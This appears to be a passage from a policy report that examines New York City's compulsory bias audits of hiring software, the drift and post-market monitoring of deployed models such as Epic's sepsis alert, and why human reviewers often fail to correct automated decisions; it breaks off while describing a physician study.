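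The New York audits are not fully comparable. A ratio that divides a group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group cannot exceed 1.0, but Gerchick and colleagues found at least one higher ratio in 54% of the audits, mostly because auditors had chosen different comparison groups. A clearer rule about which group to use could fix this.

A more serious objection is that audits can give false reassurance. *Understanding Your Assessment*, an audit summary from the vendor pymetrics that appears on an employer's website, claims that the annual audit "ensures that our hiring tools are legally compliant". An audit under the New York law can't ensure this, because the law sets no minimum ratio and other laws against discrimination still apply. If an employer believes such a claim and stops looking for problems, applicants could be worse off than without the audit.

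This is a reason to change how companies report audits, but it does not show that the ratio is worthless. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors cover more groups and record the tool's version and the period the data comes from. An employer could also report how many applicants' race or sex is unknown beside each ratio, and give separate results for each job. Most of this would take little extra work, since a competent auditor needs the same information to calculate the ratio.

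## New York City's compulsory bias audits, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to enforce compulsory bias audits of commercial hiring software. The City Council passed the requirement, Local Law 144, in 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. Fairness audits are voluntary for most employers elsewhere, so New York is a test of whether making audits compulsory can fix the weaknesses of voluntary ones.

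### What the law requires

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", which are programs that use machine learning, statistics or AI to score, rank, classify or recommend candidates, and that "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement. The law applies to screening as well as final decisions about hiring and promotion. The job must be at a New York office at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, excludes software that searches a bank of CVs or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job.

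A computer must also work out at least some of the tool's inputs or their weights. *Auditing Work* points out that this requirement excludes a scoring formula whose weights a manager set by hand, even if the manager meant to discriminate.

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) lets a first-time user of a tool rely entirely on other employers' data, but an employer that already uses the tool must contribute its own data to a pooled audit. The employer then posts a summary of the audit on its website, with the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the date the employer started using the tool.

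Candidates who live in the city must also receive notice at least 10 business days before the employer uses the tool. A general notice on the employer's careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer may refuse to provide one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to opt out, which is stronger than what the rule provides.

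The New York City Council's text of the law sets a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but notes that the law does not make clear whether to count violations by tool, applicant or job posting.

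Local Law 144 does not penalise employers for a bad audit result. In one of the worked examples in the city's rule, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". Only 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, so the impact ratio is 0.33. An employer with that result would comply with the law by publishing it.

The law relies on publicity. *Auditing Work* describes the reasoning that if applicants can see how a tool treats people like them, employers and vendors will have a reason to choose fairer tools. But for this to work, an applicant has to find the audit, understand it and be able to afford to apply elsewhere. Wright and colleagues add that no law requires employers to publish the biases of their human recruiters, so the applicant cannot tell whether a human review would be fairer.

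### How an employer can decide that its tool is exempt

Under the city's rule, a tool "substantially assists" a decision if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

Suppose a retailer ranks applicants by a software score worth 40%, an interview worth 30% and experience worth 30%. The law covers the software because its score counts for more than either of the other criteria. If the retailer changes the weights to 35%, 35% and 30%, the law no longer applies because the score doesn't outweigh the interview, even though the software still has almost as much influence. But if the retailer used the score alone to decide whom to interview, the law would apply whatever weights it used later.

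Two employers can therefore use the same product while only one has to publish an audit. Applicants cannot see the weights. Wright and colleagues also point out that the law provides no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that its tool is exempt.

For *Auditing Work*, researchers interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023 and got the impression that most companies had reached that decision. The researchers blame industry lobbying for narrowing the definition. They were not neutral, since some had submitted comments on the draft rules, and auditors would get more business from a broader law. The city's history of the rule partly supports the researchers' account. The department changed the definition of a covered tool in its second draft "to ensure greater focus", although the final version broadened the list of techniques that count as machine learning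 or AI.

Auditors also had trouble with the definition of an auditor. The rule disqualifies anyone who has a financial stake, helped to develop or use the tool, or works for the employer or vendor during the audit. But the city does not approve auditors, and the interviewees disagreed widely about who was a legitimate one. *Auditing Work* identifies four roles that auditors took on.

Getting data was difficult partly because the law puts the duty on the employer, while the vendor often controls the model and the data behind it. The city has little power over vendors based elsewhere. The employer's auditor may have to request records from a vendor that has no legal duty to provide them. If applicants have not stated their race or sex, the auditor is not allowed to estimate it, for example from their names. This prevents wrong guesses but leaves gaps in the results.

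### Looking for the audits

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search employers' public websites for audits and notices. Of the 391 employers they checked, 18 (5%) had posted an audit and 13 (3%) a notice. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an article about the findings, reports 14 audits and 12 notices among 267 employers, but the percentages are similar.

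These figures do not mean that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer without a visible audit might not use a covered tool, or might have judged its tool exempt. It might never have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have commissioned an audit and decided not to publish it, or posted it where the students did not find it. An employer without a visible notice might have emailed one to candidates, which the law allows.

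Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The 373 employers without a visible audit could account for anything from no breaches to hundreds, depending on how many used a covered tool. The students could not find out how many did, because they had no power to make employers reveal what software they used.

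The audits that employers did post looked good. Gerchick and colleagues collected 13 distinct reports containing 386 impact ratios, and 96% of these were above 0.80. The tools may have treated most groups similarly, or employers with worse results may have kept them private. A published ratio of 0.60 could help a rejected applicant sue, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fines. The researchers suggested that a company's lawyers might therefore consider it safer to break Local Law 144. That motive is plausible, but it is not evidence of how many employers acted on it.

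### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year looking for every audit posted between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits of tools from 22 vendors. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted an audit, although an industry report found that more than 98% used software to track applicants. The law does not cover all such software, so the gap does not measure how many companies broke it.

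In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80. This is compatible with the earlier finding that 96% of ratios were above that level, because each audit contains many ratios. The 13 reports in the earlier study had about 30 each, so if 4% were low, there would be slightly more than one per report on average. All the low ratios in the larger collection were for groups defined by race, or by race and sex together, so an employer that quoted only its ratio for women would have missed them. Some of these groups are small, so chance may account for some of the low ratios.

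Much of the information needed to interpret the ratios was missing. Some applicants' race or sex was unknown in 83% of the audits. The researchers could not identify the job in 62% of them, or the date the employer started using the tool in 86%, although the law requires employers to publish that date.

Because of these gaps, the researchers could not tell whether the tools had become fairer. Some employers or auditors overwrote the old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. Some 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's. Without version numbers, a better ratio in 2024 could reflect a change in the software, in the applicants or in the auditor's choice of data.

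They also could not tell whether any particular employer was discriminating. Two of the six authors work for the ACLU, which campaigns against discriminatory hiring software, but the team published its data and code, so a sceptical employer can check the results.

### The state audits the enforcer

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. They found at least 17 potential problems in the published bias audits of 32 companies, where the department had found one.

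Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. One company could account for several violations. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected and could gain work from stricter enforcement.

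The department had taken the names of the 32 companies from publications by Cornell University and the ACLU that listed employers with published audits. Its staff were therefore checking employers that had made some effort to comply, and could not have found any that had published nothing. According to DLA Piper, staff did not use the department's "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, although both were available to them.

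The department relied mainly on complaints, and it received only two about hiring tools in the period, according to Hoodline (2026). The state's auditors tested 311, the city's public hotline, by calling 12 times to complain about a hiring tool. Only three calls went to the right place, according to a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* (2026), and DLA Piper likewise puts the share misrouted at 75%. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

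If the hotline also lost three out of every four real complaints, the two that arrived would represent about eight attempts in two years. That is still very few for a city of more than eight million people, so bad routing is probably not the main reason for the low number. A more basic problem is that complainants need information they are unlikely to have. The department asks them to name the tool, give its type and explain the suspected violation. A candidate whose employer illegally failed to send a notice may not know that a tool was involved.

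The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which offers little reassurance because it had not looked for employers without audits. It also said that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. That explanation conflicts with Wright and colleagues' claim that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller concluded that the department does have that power.

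The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, check whether employers renew their audits and ask for demonstrations of tools. It refused to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that didn't depend on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the state's auditors had identified. These measures would therefore mostly improve the scrutiny of employers that had already published something.

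### Enforcement and oversight in 2026

The department has since become more ambitious. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the agency more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) warns companies to expect complex, data-driven investigations and advises them to list their automated hiring tools. But most of the recent initiatives it describes concern consumer issues such as personalised pricing, hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions. In a speech this autumn, Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws against technology companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). Local Law 144 is one such law, and a published penalty against an employer with no audit would be the clearest sign that the new approach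 extends to it.

The City Council has also responded with a proposal, described by Hoodline, for a city office that would receive complaints about unlawful uses of AI and recommend enforcement. The Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires research into how automated employment tools affect employees. The office would help people who already suspect a tool, and the research might reveal effects that nobody has complained about.

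State auditors found that the city also relies on self-reporting to oversee its own use of AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes progress, including definitions of AI, preliminary guidance on generative AI and a citywide steering committee. But some risk assessments were voluntary, and the city relied on agencies to report which AI tools they used. An agency that overlooks a tool can escape scrutiny, much as an employer can by deciding that its tool is exempt. The city's technology office said it was reviewing the recommendations.

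### Four explanations for the results

The number of audits under Local Law 144 showed no sign of growth in 2024. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports for 2023, which leaves 19 for 2024, and they could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25. Some employers may have stopped using their tools, and their search ended in early November. Still, the number of audits should have grown if the law's main problem were its newness. The defence that the law is too new to judge is a good reason for caution about the website search, which took place when employers were still looking for auditors in a new industry. The Comptroller's audit came a year after the count, so the count doesn't cover any response to it by employers.

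Weak enforcement is the best-supported explanation. The hotline test, the unused workbook and the 17 missed problems all show that the department did its job badly, which helps explain why faulty audits stayed online. Weak enforcement explains less well why most employers posted nothing, because an inspector who visited the retailer with weights of 35%, 35% and 30% would find no violation.

The loose definition explains those missing audits better, but the evidence for it is less direct. The rule let employers exempt themselves, and the interviews suggest that many did. To find out how many, the department could ask a random sample of large employers what software they use and how much weight they give its output. It has agreed to use interviews and demonstrations when it investigates, but this survey would require it to look for violations without a complaint, which it has declined to do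 routinely.

The wrong measure would be a problem even if every employer complied. More than half the audits had a ratio below 0.80, and Local Law 144 did not require employers to investigate a low ratio or change their tools. If nothing changes for applicants, such an audit is compliance theatre. Poor measurement does not explain why so few audits appeared, though that may be partly because employers feared a low ratio could help someone sue them.

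Fixing one problem at a time may achieve little. In a hypothetical group of 100 employers that use scoring software, the law covers 30, and 10 of those publish an audit. Perfect enforcement would raise the number of audits to 30. Broadening the definition to cover all 100 employers would raise it to about 33 if only a third still complied. Doing both would produce 100 audits, but biased tools could remain in use unless employers also had to act on bad results. Adding that duty first could backfire, because an employer expecting a low ratio would have even more reason to avoid the law by setting its weights at 35%, 35% and 30%.

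## Why approval goes out of date and what continuous monitoring needs

New York's law lets an employer rely on a bias audit for a year, even though the tool may not keep behaving as it did in the test. Hospitals that approve a medical alert and lenders that approve a scoring model often set no end date for the approval. Drift, meaning any later change that makes the test results unreliable, can make that approval worthless.

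### Five kinds of drift

A system's inputs can change after it is approved. Suppose a hospital uses software that alerts staff to sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. The software catches 90% of cases that begin before patients arrive and 60% of those that begin in the hospital, which are harder to spot. If two-thirds of cases begin before arrival, it catches 80% overall. The hospital then opens a cancer ward, and two-thirds of cases now begin in the hospital. The software now catches 70% overall, although it is as good as before at spotting each type.

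The link between inputs and outcomes can also change, which researchers call concept drift. When the invented lender built its model, applicants with a certain income and level of debt repaid 95% of the time. Rents then rose, and applicants with the same figures now repay 88% of the time. Their applications look the same, so the lender's analysts won't notice the change until the loans go bad. If *x* is the inputs and *y* the outcome, the cancer ward changed P(*x*) and the higher rents changed P(*y* | *x*).

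Staff can start using the scores in a way that nobody tested. The hospital tested whether high scores find sick patients, but a busy nurse may start treating a low score as a sign that a patient can wait.

A vendor that hosts the software can replace the model overnight without telling anyone, and a cut-off score of 30 may then catch far fewer patients than before. Some newer AI systems can change even without an update, because they save notes from one session and use them in later ones. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that such a system can later treat a saved error as established knowledge. Their perspective article gives no estimate of how often this happens.

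Finally, the system's decisions can change the data that people use to judge it. If an alert leads a doctor to treat an infection before it becomes sepsis, the hospital's records will show a false alarm. Alerts can also make the system look more accurate than it is. Researchers often count a case as sepsis only if a doctor ordered laboratory cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order both can cause a patient without sepsis to be counted as a correct prediction.

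Drift is a familiar problem in medicine. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, describe changes in clinical practice, patients and information systems as a well-documented source of declining accuracy.

### How long a drop goes unnoticed

Suppose the hospital has 200 cases of sepsis a month. The software used to catch 80% of them, or 160. It now catches 70%, or 140, so it misses 20 more patients every month.

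If the hospital checks the software once a year and the drop could come at any time, it will find the problem after six months on average. By then the software will have missed 120 extra patients.

A monthly check is faster, but the hospital can't react to every dip, because the monthly figure also varies by chance. The usual size of that variation is the standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the true catch rate and *n* the number of cases. With a rate of 80% and 200 cases, it is about 2.8 percentage points. Suppose the hospital sets an alarm for when the rate is more than two standard errors below 80%, which means the software caught 148 cases or fewer.

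While the software still works properly, this alarm goes off in about 2% of months, or roughly once in four years. After the drop to 70%, it goes off in the first month about 90% of the time. The average wait is 1.1 months, and in that time the software misses about 22 extra patients instead of 120.

Small groups are much harder to protect. If 20 of the 200 monthly cases are in one ethnic group, the standard error for that group is almost 9 points, and the alarm goes off only when the software catches 12 or fewer of them. If the group's rate falls to 70%, the alarm goes off in only about 23% of months, so the average wait is over four months. The hospital could set this alarm at one standard error instead. It would detect the drop in the first month 58% of the time, but also give a false alarm about one month in five.

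Even so, a weak alarm for the group is better than relying on the overall figure. If the software's catch rate falls to 50% for this group and stays at 80% for everyone else, the group's own alarm has about an 87% chance of going off in the first month. The overall alarm has only about a 17% chance, because the software still catches 77% of all cases.

All of these figures depend on the hospital learning about every case, including the ones the software missed, at the end of the month. If the hospital takes three months to find out, the software will miss another 60 patients while the hospital waits.

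This kind of check is needed even when doctors are careful. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one report, from systemic oversight, such as a designer watching many cases for drift. A doctor could review every sepsis alert perfectly and never notice the fall from 80% to 70%, because the extra missed patients don't trigger alerts.

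### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known medical model to disappoint after launch is a sepsis model from Epic, whose records software about half of US hospitals use. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, about 7% of which involved sepsis. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1.0. Epic's model got 0.63, which *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) calls "substantially worse" than the performance Epic had reported.

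In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but considered its definition of sepsis, which was based on billing codes, imprecise and not what matters to patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83.

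The Michigan result for the Epic model shows that a developer can test a model honestly and still learn very little about how it will perform at a particular hospital. That is a reason to test locally before relying on a model as well as afterwards. People often cite the Epic model as a case of drift, but the Michigan result doesn't show that it got worse, because it may never have worked well there.

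Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. The new version was better at every site and on every measure.

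The model still behaved very differently from place to place. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed to set its cut-off at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off, it would have caught fewer cases. At these settings, only 13% to 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. At Michigan, the test excluded 30% of sepsis cases because those patients became ill within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. The model's early scores are unreliable without one.

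Wong and colleagues also looked for the feedback problem. Doctors diagnosed sepsis about as often after the new version arrived as before, which makes it less likely that the alerts were creating cases. The study did not measure whether the new version saved lives. Its data on the new version came from the first two to about 17 months after each site switched, so the results are limited evidence of how well the model will last.

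The response to the 2021 result was slow. Michigan used the original model for its alerts until it switched in late 2024, more than three years after its own researchers had published their criticism. It may have judged that a weak alert was better than none. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

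### Whether fairness changes too

A model's accuracy can change within weeks. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, describes a COVID-19 diagnostic model with an AUC of about 0.70 over its first 19 weeks in use. When researchers divided that time into four periods, the AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.74. Some of this variation may be due to chance, but a hospital that saw only the average would not know the AUC had varied.

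The evidence on fairness mostly compares different places rather than changes over time. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* examined models that predict which patients will soon return to hospital, using data from Maryland and Florida. Even with the same model, the gaps in error rates between Black and white patients varied between hospitals. At most Maryland hospitals, two of the models produced more false alarms for Black patients and more missed cases for white patients. Florida had more hospitals with severe gaps.

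A hospital's patients can change over five years as much as they differ between two hospitals today, so gaps like these probably change over time. Following the same hospitals for several years would test this inference properly. Wong and colleagues' fairness audit found no group for which Epic's new model performed unexpectedly badly, but it too covers only the period after launch.

### How many hospitals check

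Each year the American Hospital Association asks hospitals about their information technology. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report the answers of hospitals that use predictive AI, such as sepsis alerts:

| Local check | Most or all models, 2023 | Most or all models, 2024 | Some or few models, 2024 | Don't know, 2024 |
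|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| After launch | not asked | 58% | 20% | 18% |

The trend is the main evidence that hospitals can improve at this quickly. But the last column shows that about one in five respondents did not know whether anyone had checked the AI for bias, even though the survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology.

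*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey but included hospitals whose models are not part of their records software. Its figures were lower: 66% of hospitals had checked most or all of their models for accuracy, 53% had checked them for bias, and 53% had checked them after launch. About a third had done none of the three for most of their models.

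Even these figures may be too high. Only about half of the hospitals answered the survey, and those that did were describing their own conduct. The question about checks after launch also covered single evaluations, so a hospital that looked at its sepsis alert once, three months after installing it, could truthfully say yes.

Some hospitals may skip the checks because of cost, a lack of technical skill or financial incentive, or a belief that they aren't required, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025). In the 2023 survey, hospitals with high profit margins and those in larger groups were more likely to check. Patients at poorer hospitals may therefore get the same software with less protection.

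*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) also found that the share of hospitals using generative AI rose from 32% in 2024 to 77% in 2025. The most common use is software that listens to a consultation and writes the clinical note. A hospital can eventually find out whether a patient had sepsis, but somebody has to compare a note with the conversation to find out whether it left something out.

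### What monitoring needs

Continuous monitoring means measuring a system repeatedly while it is in use, with thresholds that oblige a named person to act. It has six requirements:

- outcome labels that arrive in time
- data on groups
- thresholds fixed in advance
- a named owner
- the power to pause the system or return to an earlier version
- channels for complaints and incidents

Outcome labels record what happened, such as whether a patient had sepsis. They have to include people the system did not flag, or the hospital cannot count the cases the system missed. When the outcome takes years to appear, as with a loan, monitoring can use an early sign instead. The lender could count borrowers who miss a payment in their first 90 days, as long as it later checks that these are largely the people who default.

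Without group data, the hospital cannot see a drop that affects 20 of 200 patients a month. It should also track how many patients have no recorded group, because a rise in that number could hide a change.

The hospital should set its thresholds before it sees the results, because people are good at explaining away bad news. A manager who sees 72% in January can blame the flu season. The hospital should also compare each month's rate with the rate at approval. If it compares each month only with the one before, a loss of one point a month will rarely set off the alarm, and after ten months the rate will have fallen from 80% to 70%. Statistical thresholds are not enough for a very large system. With 20,000 cases a month, a fall of one point would set off the alarm, so someone has to decide whether a fall of that size matters.

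A named owner is someone who has to respond when monitoring detects a problem. Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals had more than one person or group accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter had four. Several evaluators may notice more problems than one would, but each may leave the response to the others.

The owner also needs the authority to act. Marcus Schabacker, who runs the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, told a conference in November that hospitals should decide who has that authority before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) distinguishes three decisions: overriding the tool immediately, suspending it across a unit, and judging that it is safe to restart. The third is easy to overlook, but if nobody is responsible for it, the tool may stay off for months, or a manager who wants it back may turn it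 on without checking that it is safe.

A hospital that pauses its software needs a fallback. The four health systems that tested Epic's new model could not first run both versions silently, because they depended on the alerts for patient care. If nurses would catch 110 of the hospital's 200 monthly cases without the software, switching it off when it catches 140 would do harm, and the owner should keep it running while someone repairs it. Returning to an earlier version may be better still, but only if the vendor has kept that version and the contract gives the hospital a right to it. The contract should also require the vendor to announce updates in advance, so that the hospital can test them.

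Complaints and incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, such as the nurse's use of low scores. The legal scholar Price argues in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that medical AI errors often go unnoticed. A specific injury with an obvious link to AI might be reported to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but worse performance for one group does not fit the usual reports. Even a hospital that notices such a problem has no obvious way to tell others. ECRI has tried to fill part of this gap by opening its problem-reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). It also has an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use and is looking for hospitals to take part, though Schabacker gave no timetable.

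### Dashboards without a duty to act

Many companies monitor AI with a dashboard, a screen of charts that updates automatically. Suppose the hospital's dashboard shows that the share of sepsis cases its software catches fell from 80% to 70% in March, and the chart turns red. The data team assumes that the doctors have seen it, the doctors assume that the vendor is working on it, and the software keeps missing 20 extra patients a month.

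The dashboard gives the hospital years of charts to show an inspector, but it doesn't make patients safer. It may make them less safe if doctors become less careful because they believe someone is monitoring the software.

The remedy is a written rule that specifies a threshold, who must act when it is crossed, and by when. For example, if the software catches 148 cases or fewer in a month, the head of emergency medicine must investigate within seven days and then repair the software, pause it or record why neither is necessary. The last option is important because some alarms are false and some drops are harmless. An inspector can then compare the alarms with the decisions. If all nine alarms led to "no action necessary", either the threshold is wrong or the rule is also just for show.

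A dashboard without such a rule can still be useful if a conscientious analyst watches it and someone senior listens to them, but that protection ends when the analyst changes jobs.

### Alarm fatigue, cost and privacy

People who get too many false alarms start to ignore all alarms, which is known as alarm fatigue. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* discusses a tool that shows radiologists how far to trust each AI finding, and warns that false alarms could add to their mental workload and reduce their trust in the AI. Monitoring can cause the same problem for managers. If a hospital checks 40 models every month, once for all patients and once for each of four patient groups, it runs 200 checks a month. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, it will get about four false alarms a month.

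Responding to alarms in two stages would help. The owner would only have to look at the data after a first alarm, but would have to decide whether to pause the model if a second came the next month. If false alarms are independent of each other, the hospital would get about one false double alarm a year. The response would be slower, however. The sepsis software would set off both alarms in the first two months after its drop only 81% of the time, and would miss 20 more patients during the extra month. Silencing alarms is a poorer solution. Wong and colleagues found that suppressing repeat sepsis alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of those remaining were still false.

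Cost is a harder objection to answer. Software can label sepsis cases cheaply from laboratory results and prescriptions, but it makes mistakes, so a clinician should check a sample. If each chart takes 15 minutes, checking 50 a month takes about 12 hours for one model. The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, proposes testing AI devices less and less often as long as their results stay stable. This would save money, but a model that has been stable for three years can still change suddenly when the vendor updates it. The hospital should go back to frequent checks after any update, new use or large change in its patient population.

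Some small hospitals could not afford even that. They could share the work, or buy fewer models and monitor those properly. Buying fewer is not always better for patients, because an unmonitored alert may save more lives than no alert. But a hospital that cannot afford to check its alert cannot know whether it does.

The privacy objection is that monitoring requires sensitive data, including race and health, about people who never agreed to take part in a test. Much of the monitoring can use totals instead of names. Wong and colleagues analysed each site's data separately and combined only the results, so no patient's data moved between sites. Paragon's proposal would similarly keep patient data from the manufacturer and the manufacturer's code from the hospital. Even with totals, colleagues may be able to guess who the missed cases were in a group of 20 patients a month, but the hospital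 can restrict who sees figures for small groups. If the hospital refuses to collect the data, patients keep more privacy, but a failure that affects only their group may go unnoticed for years.

### Post-market monitoring under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires some of this for high-risk systems, once those duties apply. Under Article 72, a provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, must run post-market monitoring. The provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. It must include a monitoring plan in the system's technical documentation. The effort should be proportionate to the risk.

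The word "actively" means that a provider cannot just wait for complaints. But the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, holds much of the evidence. If the invented lender buys a credit-scoring model, only the lender knows who repaid. The Act therefore requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and to pass on relevant information. If the lender has reason to think that the model presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, the lender must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. A lender that builds its own model has the duties of both provider and deployer.

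Article 72 sets no threshold for an unacceptable drop in accuracy. However, the provider must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, so regulators and customers can compare later results with that figure. A provider that finds its system no longer meets the Act's requirements must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. A vendor update requires a new assessment if it makes a substantial change that the provider did not plan for in the original one. Smaller updates do not, although several together could change a model's results considerably.

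Providers must also report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. They usually have 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident, or 10 days for a death. These deadlines don't help if the provider never learns of the incident, and people wrongly refused a loan by a lender's model can rarely tell that the decision was wrong.

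## Why a human reviewer often changes nothing

Monitoring finds problems across many cases, but most responsible-AI programmes rely on a human reviewer, like the invented lender's credit officer, to catch mistakes about individuals. This oversight is nominal if the reviewer reviews or approves the outputs but cannot or does not correct them.

Suppose the lender's model refuses an applicant because her credit file includes another woman's missed payments. The officer might let the refusal stand for any of three reasons:

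- The officer cannot see the error. The screen shows the score and gives "missed payments" as the main reason, but it doesn't show that the file contains two dates of birth.
- The officer has no time to look. If the lender refuses 8,000 applications a year, one officer working 1,600 hours has 12 minutes for each. If the number of refusals grows fivefold and the lender hires nobody, that falls to less than two and a half minutes.
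- The officer sees the error and goes along with the model anyway. If someone the officer approved later defaults, a manager will ask why. Nobody will ask about a good borrower whom the lender turned away.

Showing the officer the full file would fix only the first of these problems. An officer with no time would not read it, and an officer who fears being blamed for a default would read it and still confirm the refusal.

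### Automation bias and lost skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It can lead to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. A nurse who assumes that a patient with a low sepsis score can wait may be making this error. Automation bias can also lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reports, for example, that police in London believed a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. Green also cites research showing that experts are susceptible, and that training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

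People may defer to a machine because checking its decisions takes a long time and uncovers few mistakes, rather than because they are lazy. If one in 50 automated credit refusals contains a mistake that the credit officer could correct, and each check takes 12 minutes, the officer works for ten hours on average to find each mistake. An officer whose manager counts completed files will soon start to skim them.

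In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation, a problem that gets worse with time. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) explain it in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and awareness of what is going on, so they are least prepared to step in when it matters most. A credit officer who has assessed thousands of applications from scratch knows what a strange file looks like. After five years of confirming automated scores, the officer may be slower to notice one, and a new colleague may never have learned how.

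People can lose some vigilance much faster. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which people who received direct answers from an AI came to rely on it more. They were also worse at detecting its later errors, even obvious ones.

Bainbridge also thought that supervising automation could be "an impossible task". Organisations usually automate a job because the machine does it better than people, and then ask those people to judge whether the machine is right. This is a strong objection to asking a credit officer to second-guess the model's estimate of default risk, but a weaker one to review in general, because a reviewer can be worse than the machine overall and still have information the machine lacks. For example, the officer could phone the applicant and learn that the missed payments belong to someone else.

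### Doctors with a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI that doctors have reason to trust begins to fail. They told 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, that an AI for detecting abnormal heart sounds had been 96% accurate in earlier tests.

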